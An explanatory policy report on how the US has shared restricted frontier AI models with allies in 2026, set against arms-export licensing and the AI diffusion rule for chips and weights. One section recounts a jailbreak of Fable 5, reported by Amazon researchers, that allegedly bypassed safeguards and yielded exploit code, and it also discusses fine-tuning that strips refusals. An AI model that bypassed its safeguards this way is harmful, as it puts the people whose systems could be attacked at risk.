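# Tiered Allied Access to Frontier AI, Modeled on Defense-Trade Licensing

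## What is a tiered allied access regime?

A tiered allied access regime is a standing rule under which a country that produces advanced AI gives some foreign states, or organizations inside them, better access to its restricted models than others get. A tier is a class of recipients that get the same access on the same terms. The restricted models are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Allies worry most about two American suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

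The rule is a standing one rather than a one-off favor, so each ally knows beforehand which class it belongs to, what that class receives and what it must do to stay there. No such rule was in force in late 2026. Washington had a looser practice of picking "trusted partners," which got a restricted model early or in a fuller version, and it never published how it picked them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, in a program few people understood. CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at the G7 summit in June 2026, pitched privileged access for trusted partners as a way of working with allies.

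The arms trade has sorted friends from strangers for decades, and officials now describe access to AI in its vocabulary.

### The vocabulary of export control

Suppose an American company designs a military radar and keeps a drawing of the antenna. Two sets of US export rules might apply. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defense articles and the information needed to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The antenna drawing falls under the ITAR, whose definition of technical data, in the eCFR's *Technical data*, includes blueprints and drawings.

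If the company sends the drawing to a customer in Italy, that is an export, and the company needs a license or an exemption. A license is a State Department document permitting that particular transfer. An exemption (the EAR term is "exception") is a provision in the rules that allows the transfer without a license. The eCFR's *General Policies and Processes* requires a company that must register with the State Department to do so before using an exemption. The company must also record who received the item, when, by what method and for what stated end use, and it generally cannot use an exemption for countries on a prohibited list.

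If the company shows the same drawing to an Italian engineer in its own office in Ohio, the law treats this as a "deemed export," even though nothing has left the country. The two rulebooks differ on which country the export is to. Under the ITAR definitions in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), it is an export to every country where the engineer holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. Under the EAR, as set out in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts. If the engineer gave up Chinese citizenship to become Italian, sharing a radar drawing controlled by the ITAR is an export to both China and Italy, while sharing a machine tool drawing controlled by the EAR is an export only to Italy. An engineer with a US green card raises no issue, since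 BIS's *What is a deemed export?* exempts permanent residents along with citizens and certain protected individuals.

The Italian customer also needs new approval to pass the drawing to a subcontractor in Turin or use it for a different radar, because either would change the end user or the end use. This is called a "retransfer." ITAR strictly calls a transfer to another country a "reexport," but "retransfer" in the broad sense covers both. The State Department checks on end use through its Blue Lantern monitoring program.

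The department can also revoke, suspend or amend a license or an exemption "without prior notice" whenever it thinks this advisable. Revocation prevents further disclosures, but it can't undo one that has already happened, such as the engineer in Ohio seeing the drawing.

This vocabulary suits things that move, such as crates, files or knowledge in someone's head. It works well enough for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run a copy without the developer. It is a poor fit for hosted access, because the customer uses the model over a network and the weights never leave the provider's servers. When the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026, it treated remote use as a release of controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*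 (2026) called that position novel, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

### What a supplier could share

"Access" can mean anything from a login to the knowledge needed to build the next model. The levels below are ordered from least access to most.

| What the supplier shares | What the recipient gains | Can the supplier take it back? |
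|---|---|---|
| The public product, hosted | General use, with all safeguards on | Yes, at once |
| A version with fewer refusals, for vetted defenders | Help with security work that the public version declines | Yes, though the recipient keeps what it found |
| Access before release | Time to test the model and repair weaknesses | Only until release; after that, by withholding the next model |
| The right to fine-tune | A model fitted to the recipient's own data and tasks | Yes, if the altered weights stay with the provider |
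| Weights run in a guarded facility on allied soil | Local service, with sensitive data kept at home | Partly, depending on who controls the building and the keys |
| A copy of the weights | Private use, free modification, no off switch | No |
| Training methods | The knowledge to build successors | No |

Even access to the public product is a privilege that can be withdrawn. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Either the company or the U.S. government can cut off an ally that relies on hosted access.

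Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests and put filters around them, but these safeguards also block some legitimate work, so access with fewer refusals is valuable. A request to find an exploitable flaw in a bank's software looks much the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or a thief, so a cautious model refuses both. Vetting users lets developers relax the safeguards for those they approve. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, Fable, which has stronger safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos, which is for approved organizations. OpenAI varies access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model by user and purpose, as the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, notes in arguing for allied access. Such access is easy to withdraw. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)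 recounts that the European Union negotiated for weeks over Mythos, received an offer and lost it within days. However, users who lose access keep any list of flaws the model has already found, even if they should not have been trusted with it.

Access before release, which can be granted for any version of a model, gives testers time to look for dangerous abilities and defenders time to patch their systems before attackers get the same tool. This access can be conditional. In September 2026, the White House wanted to review models before they were tested by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By October it had dropped its objection to early sharing with the British, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's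 testing of AI models* (2026). The US government can also get early access under an executive order of June 2, 2026, which set up what HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for federal review lasting up to 30 days. Earlier access may not always be better, however. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, cautions that tests before deployment are limited and cannot by themselves establish how useful a model will be in a real operation.

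Fine-tuning means further training on the recipient's own examples, which changes the weights. A navy could adapt a model to its maintenance records, or a small country to its own language. On a hosted service, the altered copy stays with the provider, who can switch it off. Enough of the right examples can also train away a model's refusals, so a supplier that allows unrestricted fine-tuning may be handing over the low-refusal version without meaning to. A US rule on model weights extends to foreign-made weights that someone has modified by fine-tuning. The rule is still printed in the EAR, but the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it.

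With weights in a guarded facility abroad, the ally gets a service that runs on its own territory and need not send government data overseas. Under both rulebooks, sending properly encrypted, unclassified technical data abroad is not an export if the keys stay with authorized people and the data stays out of certain countries. But a model has to be decrypted to answer a question, and its protection then depends on the locks, the guards and the terms of the agreement. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, sets out the case against such sites, using the Gulf monarchies as the example. Physical access makes it easier for the host state to steal weights and training data, and a government that expected a breakthrough could seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The danger is surely smaller in Canada or Japan, but a supplier should still settle who holds the keys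 before the machines arrive.

Once a supplier hands over a copy of a model's weights, it can cancel the license and make continued use unlawful, but the copy will still work. The recipient can run it unobserved and retrain it to do things the developer would not have allowed. The supplier still controls updates, because the copy does not improve when the developer builds a better model. This resembles what arms exporters call "build-to-print", in which a foreign manufacturer receives drawings good enough to produce an article but not the design methodology or manufacturing know-how behind it. Similarly, someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without knowing how to train a better one.

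Training methods supply that missing knowledge. The equivalent in arms is helping or training foreigners in the design or manufacture of a defense article, and even that requires approval under the ITAR (eCFR, *Defense service*). A recipient of AI training methods would still need chips and money. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training one frontier model will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. But Washington cannot take back a technique once foreign engineers have learned it.

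### Who is ranked, what they get and who decides

Much of the public argument about tiers fails to separate these choices, and the phrase "trusted partner" adds to the confusion because it has been used for different groups. When the Commerce Department eased its controls on Mythos in late June 2026, the partners Anthropic announced were US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. At the G7 that same month, the phrase referred to allied countries.

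A supplier can rank countries, organizations or individuals. Ranking countries is simple and fits the way alliances already work, but it admits careless companies in friendly countries and excludes well-run hospitals in neutral ones. Vetting organizations is slower but more discriminating. The deemed export rule already ranks individuals, and the June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. A single rule can also combine these methods, as one provision of the EAR does by testing the company, the person and the place. It lets an approved foreign company share controlled technology with an employee from a third country if the person is a permanent, regular employee and a national only of countries on a favored list, and if the sharing happens inside those countries or the United States.

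A recipient's access can depend on its purpose as well as its rank. RUSI distinguishes three communities that want access for different reasons: governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators that test its safety, and defenders who use it to fix their own systems. A supplier might sensibly give one country's evaluators a low-refusal model before release and its banks only the public product. The United States Studies Centre presents a whitelist of countries, for which Britain was reportedly lobbying, as an alternative to tiers for security agencies and vetted organizations, but a regime could use both, with the country list determining who may apply and vetting determining which applicants get access.

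A tiered regime needs someone to decide who gets access. Until July 2026, the companies decided, choosing participants for their own cybersecurity programs, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. That month, a CNBC story, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, since a government that can order a cutoff has little need for a formal approval process.

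A group of states could also decide jointly, which would give allies a say but limit the supplier's freedom to refuse. RUSI asks what published criteria would govern the decision, whoever makes it, and what recourse those excluded would have. A public statute gives the EU's AI Office the power to require access to general-purpose models for evaluation. The American order of June 2 uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government previews, so an ally cannot check whether Washington applies it consistently.

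### Why share, and why hold back

The best reason to share frontier AI with allies is joint defense. Allies run connected networks, and The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* describes wider access as a way for G7 countries to strengthen their cyber defenses against rivals such as China. Sharing is also a commercial opportunity. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration began inviting American companies to form consortia and offer complete packages of AI technology to foreign partners. The stated aims include closer ties to allies.

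A less comfortable motive is influence over allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to the models themselves.

Those who would restrict access fear theft, misuse by authoritarian governments and leakage to the Chinese military. Some also fear that more developers would compete, leaving each less time for safety testing. Winter-Levy calls this position "control" and contrasts it with "diffusion," selling widely before competitors can, and "leverage," trading access for concessions. Supporters of diffusion point to commercial satellites, where American export controls may have helped foreign rivals grow.

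Using access as leverage conflicts with using it for joint defense. Access gives the supplier leverage only if the supplier can withdraw it, and CEPA warns that Washington could grant or remove trusted-partner status at will. An ally that builds its cyber defenses around a model on those terms has to keep a second system ready in case it loses access.

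## Who abroad has been given US frontier models?

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided for itself which foreign organizations could use its strongest cybersecurity model. In June, the US government barred all foreigners from that model's successor. The government restored access for American organizations first, and by December it had not publicly said how allies could qualify.

Anthropic released four versions of Mythos that year, and reports often confuse them. HSF Kramer, for instance, calls the April model by the June model's name. The table lists who could use each restricted model and when, along with OpenAI's closest equivalent.

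| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 partner organizations, plus Britain's AI Security Institute for testing |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted cybersecurity defenders, now including Europeans |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | A small number of Anthropic's existing partners |
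| June 12 | Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organizations |
| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 | A set of US organizations |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations that apply successfully |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. The first partners included Apple and Nvidia, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months,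 possibly without safeguards, so early access gave partners a head start on fixing their software.

Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access to Mythos Preview to test what the model could do. That access did not extend to British companies, such as banks, which needed their own places in Glasswing.

The White House reportedly opposed a plan to add about 70 organizations to the program. But on June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners and the US government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that this brought the total to about 200 and that the company would not name the new organizations. Each of them still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

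Anthropic chose these organizations based on how much damage an attack on them could do. Some ran power, water, health care or communications systems. Many maintained code that other organizations, including governments, rely on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A list drawn up this way need not match US alliances. The Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, named 14 of the countries, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. They were Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Switzerland is neutral, and India has no defense treaty with the United States. Britain was not among the 14, but the list was incomplete.

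OpenAI, by contrast, decided to give European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model restricted to vetted cybersecurity defenders. The European Commission welcomed the decision in May. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* described Mythos as the more powerful model and said most governments still could not use it. It also reported that George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's program for working with governments, argued that Europe's many defenders should have the latest cyber tools. Offering Europe a useful model while its rival's was unavailable there presumably helped OpenAI's business as well as European security.

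It is less clear what the EU got from Anthropic beyond the short-lived offer of Mythos. Reports conflict on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency ever had the model. On June 17 a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post described the EU as seeking access to study the model's implications, which suggests the agency had not used it, or at least not for long.

### Washington joins the queue

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced its expansion. The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers and established who should see a powerful model first.

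A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using the classified threshold for cyber abilities. The government would then have up to 30 days to review the model before any release to "other trusted partners," whom officials and the developer would select together. An ally selected as a trusted partner would therefore still get access after the US government.

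But the order does not mention allies. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the order's examples of infrastructure operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Under a standard clause, it also creates no right enforceable against the United States, so even an American partner could not use it to sue for early access.

The order states that it does not require a license or permit to release AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export control powers to require a license for one company's models.

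### The shutdown of June 12

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

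That source spoke to Axios, whose *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

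According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend exports of the models to all destinations and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a copy seen by Reuters and reported on by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Axios noted that Anthropic was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries. The new restriction therefore fell mostly on friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States.

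Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and so cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available, so the foreign organizations using Mythos Preview probably kept their access.

The episode had consequences for foreign customers beyond the outage. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the federal government, alleging that the loss of access had significantly harmed its business. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, and presumes that the directive was the reason. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, it could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. Washington could then issue such an order with less harm at home, and allies could no longer count on angry American customers to help get it reversed.

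### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government objected to both the model and Anthropic's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported officials' concern that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

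Anthropic maintained that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. On June 12 it described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, the company gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. But less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit.

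The public evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic. It named the models that matched Fable, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The officials who claimed that the workaround unlocked Mythos gave reporters no such evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask. According to Anthropic, Commerce's own testing center later examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, much of this evidence comes through Anthropic, which gave Moussouris the report and relayed the testing center's verdict.

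It's harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included the demand but no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable that day. An official who wants a model pulled within 90 minutes may see a company as obstinate if it keeps the model running while it asks what is wrong.

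Allies had done nothing wrong in either account. Allied users lost access to Fable because of a dispute between an American company and the US government over a flaw that another American company reported. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, withholding Fable from allies did little to keep that ability from China.

### Talks at Evian

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, France, three days after the shutdown. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Lutnick, about wider access to advanced models. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters of a plan to give selected "trusted partners" access to models from firms such as Anthropic, which could have let them avoid the restrictions on foreigners. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

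That left open the most important question, which was whether the trusted partners were countries or companies. An allied government could perhaps choose which of its hospitals and banks used the model if its country was the partner, but it might have no say if the partners were companies. A White House official said only that Trump's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

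The heads of leading AI companies joined the summit on June 17. The talks produced no public agreement on access, and the next approvals went to Americans.

### American organizations return first

On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners," according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that these were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, according to Nordqvist's *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

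*Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* reports that the approval extended to those organizations' non-American employees (Park, 2026). If so, a German engineer at an approved American utility could use Mythos 5, but Germany's cybersecurity agency could not. Within two weeks, Washington had switched from basing access on nationality to basing it on employer.

OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, a limited release on the same day. The administration had asked the company to stagger the launch, starting with a smaller group of approved organizations while officials evaluated security concerns. DW, the German broadcaster, also reported that the government wanted only vetted partners to have the model at first. A request was apparently enough to get OpenAI to comply. Its main rival had just lost its best product overnight. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a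 person familiar with that episode had told Axios.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had in return promised government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

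Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more coding requests that were harmless, so when foreign users got Fable back, it was slightly less useful for ordinary programming than before.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to other domestic and international partners in Glasswing. By then the license requirement was gone, but an informal understanding between Anthropic and Washington kept foreign partners waiting. Allies could neither read that understanding nor appeal it.

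### The unpublished framework

The framework that Trump ordered in June was supposed to replace such improvisation. Officials finished it by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went over it with industry staff. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text. Companies outside the process and allied governments would therefore have to guess at the rules.

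Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several administration officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Companies heard that they should submit models close to their final form.

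The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. An ally that wants a model Washington can't later withdraw can therefore use an open one, though it will probably be less capable than the restricted models.

Nobody outside the process could tell who the trusted partners would be or whether a foreign government could become one. When Axios asked the EU and Britain, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Companies agreed to the arrangement at the August meetings, but Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the partner list.

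The secrecy is partly justified. Publishing the exact test for dangerous cyber abilities could help a developer train a model that just passes it, or show attackers which abilities worry the NSA. But that is no reason to hide whether a foreign government can apply, what security it would need or how it could contest a refusal, when arms exporters know at least that much before they apply for a license.

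Critics also doubted that developers had a real choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, argued that the framework was "voluntary" in name only. The June shutdown supports this view. If participation were voluntary, allies could bargain with the companies, but a company's promise of access may be worth little without Washington's consent.

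### From September to December

Anthropic's next release followed the same pattern. On September 1 it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Those partners were all American at first. Anthropic again said it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

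This time, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 even to Britain's AI Security Institute. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both Anthropic and OpenAI for a prior American review, according to Stan. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies," and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

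If so, the policy was easy to miss, because the British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June. American testers may have gone first then too, in which case the order of testing had not changed. But Britain's turn might now come after a model's release, too late for its tests to delay the launch or help fix the model beforehand.

According to The Straits Times, Washington's reversal in October allowed developers to give Britain early access but did not require them to. This restored the earlier voluntary arrangement, which the episode showed could be suspended by a request from one White House office.

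In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. The brief article does not mention access to models. No public agreement since July has given an ally a standing right to a restricted American model.

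Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 alongside Fable 5.2 on November 9. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic also offered it to verified US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for American government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026).

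That same day, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Fable had been the only way to use Anthropic's best underlying model without being on anyone's approved list. While the pause lasts, a foreign bank or ministry without vetted access will be limited to the models already on sale.

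## What have US export controls on AI covered?

The Commerce Department had applied export control law almost entirely to chips until June 2026, when it used that law to cut off access to Fable and Mythos. An export control on AI can cover the chips that train and run a model, the model's weights, the use of a running model from abroad, or the text and code the model produces. Washington has controlled chips since 2022. In January 2025 it wrote a rule for weights but never enforced it. The June directive was its first attempt to control access to a model itself. Outputs may already fall under older rules written with engineers and blueprints in mind.

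Allies have little reason to care about chips if they only want to use the best American model, but they need thousands of chips if they want to train their own model so that nobody else can switch it off.

### Chips and the diffusion rule

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips, and certain machines for making them, to China. A year later it extended the chip controls to more countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under a US arms embargo. Some Chinese companies got around the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries in places the rules did not cover.

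In its last week, the Biden administration tried to close that gap with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country but exempted the countries BIS trusted most. It is the closest the United States has come to a published system of tiers for AI.

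| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored (Tier 1) | The United States and 18 partners | No license, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules | No license, if the buyer stores them securely |
| Capped (Tier 2) | Most of the world | License, normally granted up to a national cap | License, normally refused |
| Embargoed (Tier 3) | China, Russia, Iran and 20 others, plus Macau | License, normally refused | License, normally refused |

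The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and because their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies.

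The controls took into account where a company's parent was based as well as where the company itself was. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the example of Volvo, which is based in Sweden, a favored country, but would have counted as Chinese because its majority owner is the Chinese carmaker Geely.

### What the country cap allowed

Each capped country could receive chips with a "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and the end of 2027. A chip's processing performance is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 was the industry's standard AI chip at the time. Patel and colleagues take its advertised speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,978.9 trillion operations a second, and multiply by 8 to get about 15,831. The cap therefore came to

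790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 chips.

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) puts the cost of the chips in the allowance at roughly $1.25 billion and notes that the number allowed would fall as chips improved. The same allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 GB300s. Either set would provide the same computing power, but the allowance became more restrictive because it stayed fixed while frontier AI advanced.

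At their advertised speed, 49,900 H100s would together perform about 10^20 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations, the point at which BIS began to control a model's weights, in about 12 days. Real clusters are slower, but even at a third of that speed they would take only five weeks. A country that pooled its whole allowance could therefore have trained a model large enough for BIS to control. It could not have kept up with leading developers for long, because they were multiplying the computing power behind their largest models every year.

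There were several ways to raise or avoid the cap. A government could double the cap by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per customer per year needed no license and did not count toward the cap. The most generous route was for BIS to approve the company that owned the data center.

BIS offered two kinds of approval. One, called "universal" approval, was open to companies from favored countries and let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries, within limits on how they distributed their computing power. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put no more than 250,000 outside the favored countries, and no more than 70,000 in any single capped country. One American company could therefore have installed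 more computing power in Poland than Poland's entire national cap.

A company from a capped country could apply for "national" approval, which covered one country at a time. The limit for each approval rose from 633 million units of processing performance in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. BIS set these limits to keep such companies about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Applicants for either kind of approval had to meet 19 sets of requirements and get the agreement of four federal departments.

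### Model weights

The diffusion rule also added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list for the first time, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimated that the threshold was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day, so no existing model was affected.

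BIS controlled model weights more strictly than chips. Smugglers have to move chips physically, which limits how many they can move, whereas a thief can copy weights endlessly. A single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model can do. BIS therefore applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exporting weights to recipients outside the favored group.

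Companies from favored countries could store model weights in capped countries without a license if they met security conditions. These included limiting how fast data could leave the machines that held the weights and letting users reach the model only through a narrow interface. An American company could have run a controlled model in Warsaw for Polish customers, but a Polish company would have needed a license to hold a copy, and BIS expected to refuse it.

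The rule also covered weights made abroad, if the developer had trained the model on chips subject to US controls. A French developer that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed a US license to give the weights to a Polish company, although both countries belong to the EU and NATO. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) called the scope of this provision "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce such claims outside the United States.

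BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that their benefits to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks for now. Users could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private, provided the extra training was small compared with the original.

BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal its weights when better ones were free to download. The threshold therefore depended on what other developers published. If a Chinese lab had released a strong open model, weaker American closed models could have become exempt.

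The only published rule on AI models deliberately placed no new restrictions on hosted access and let American and favored-country companies share controlled weights with their foreign employees without a deemed export license. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off both foreign customers and foreign employees.

### Objections and rescission

The list of favored countries left out Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. It also left out Greece and Portugal. Harithas noted that Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were in the same group as Yemen. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington did not think any of the capped countries' governments had adopted controls on AI chips like its own. Whether a country has such controls is a reasonable test for a rule about diversion, but it did not take into account that Poland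 was an ally. Harithas thought a capped country could improve its allowance but never reach the top group.

Favored countries already had more than three-quarters of the world's AI data center capacity, so defenders of the rule could argue that it would have changed little. Harithas disagreed, arguing that Malaysia had been on course to become the third-largest data center country by 2026, and that a country unlikely to build a leading model might still resent being ordered not to try. He expected some capped countries to work together on less advanced AI systems free of American control, with open models as the obvious starting point. Nobody can tell whether he was right, since the rule never came into operation.

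Patel and colleagues argued that the location limits suited Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which already had most of their computing power where the rule required it, and that the rule amounted to regulatory capture. A smaller cloud company without approval could use up a country's cap with a single cluster costing around $1 billion.

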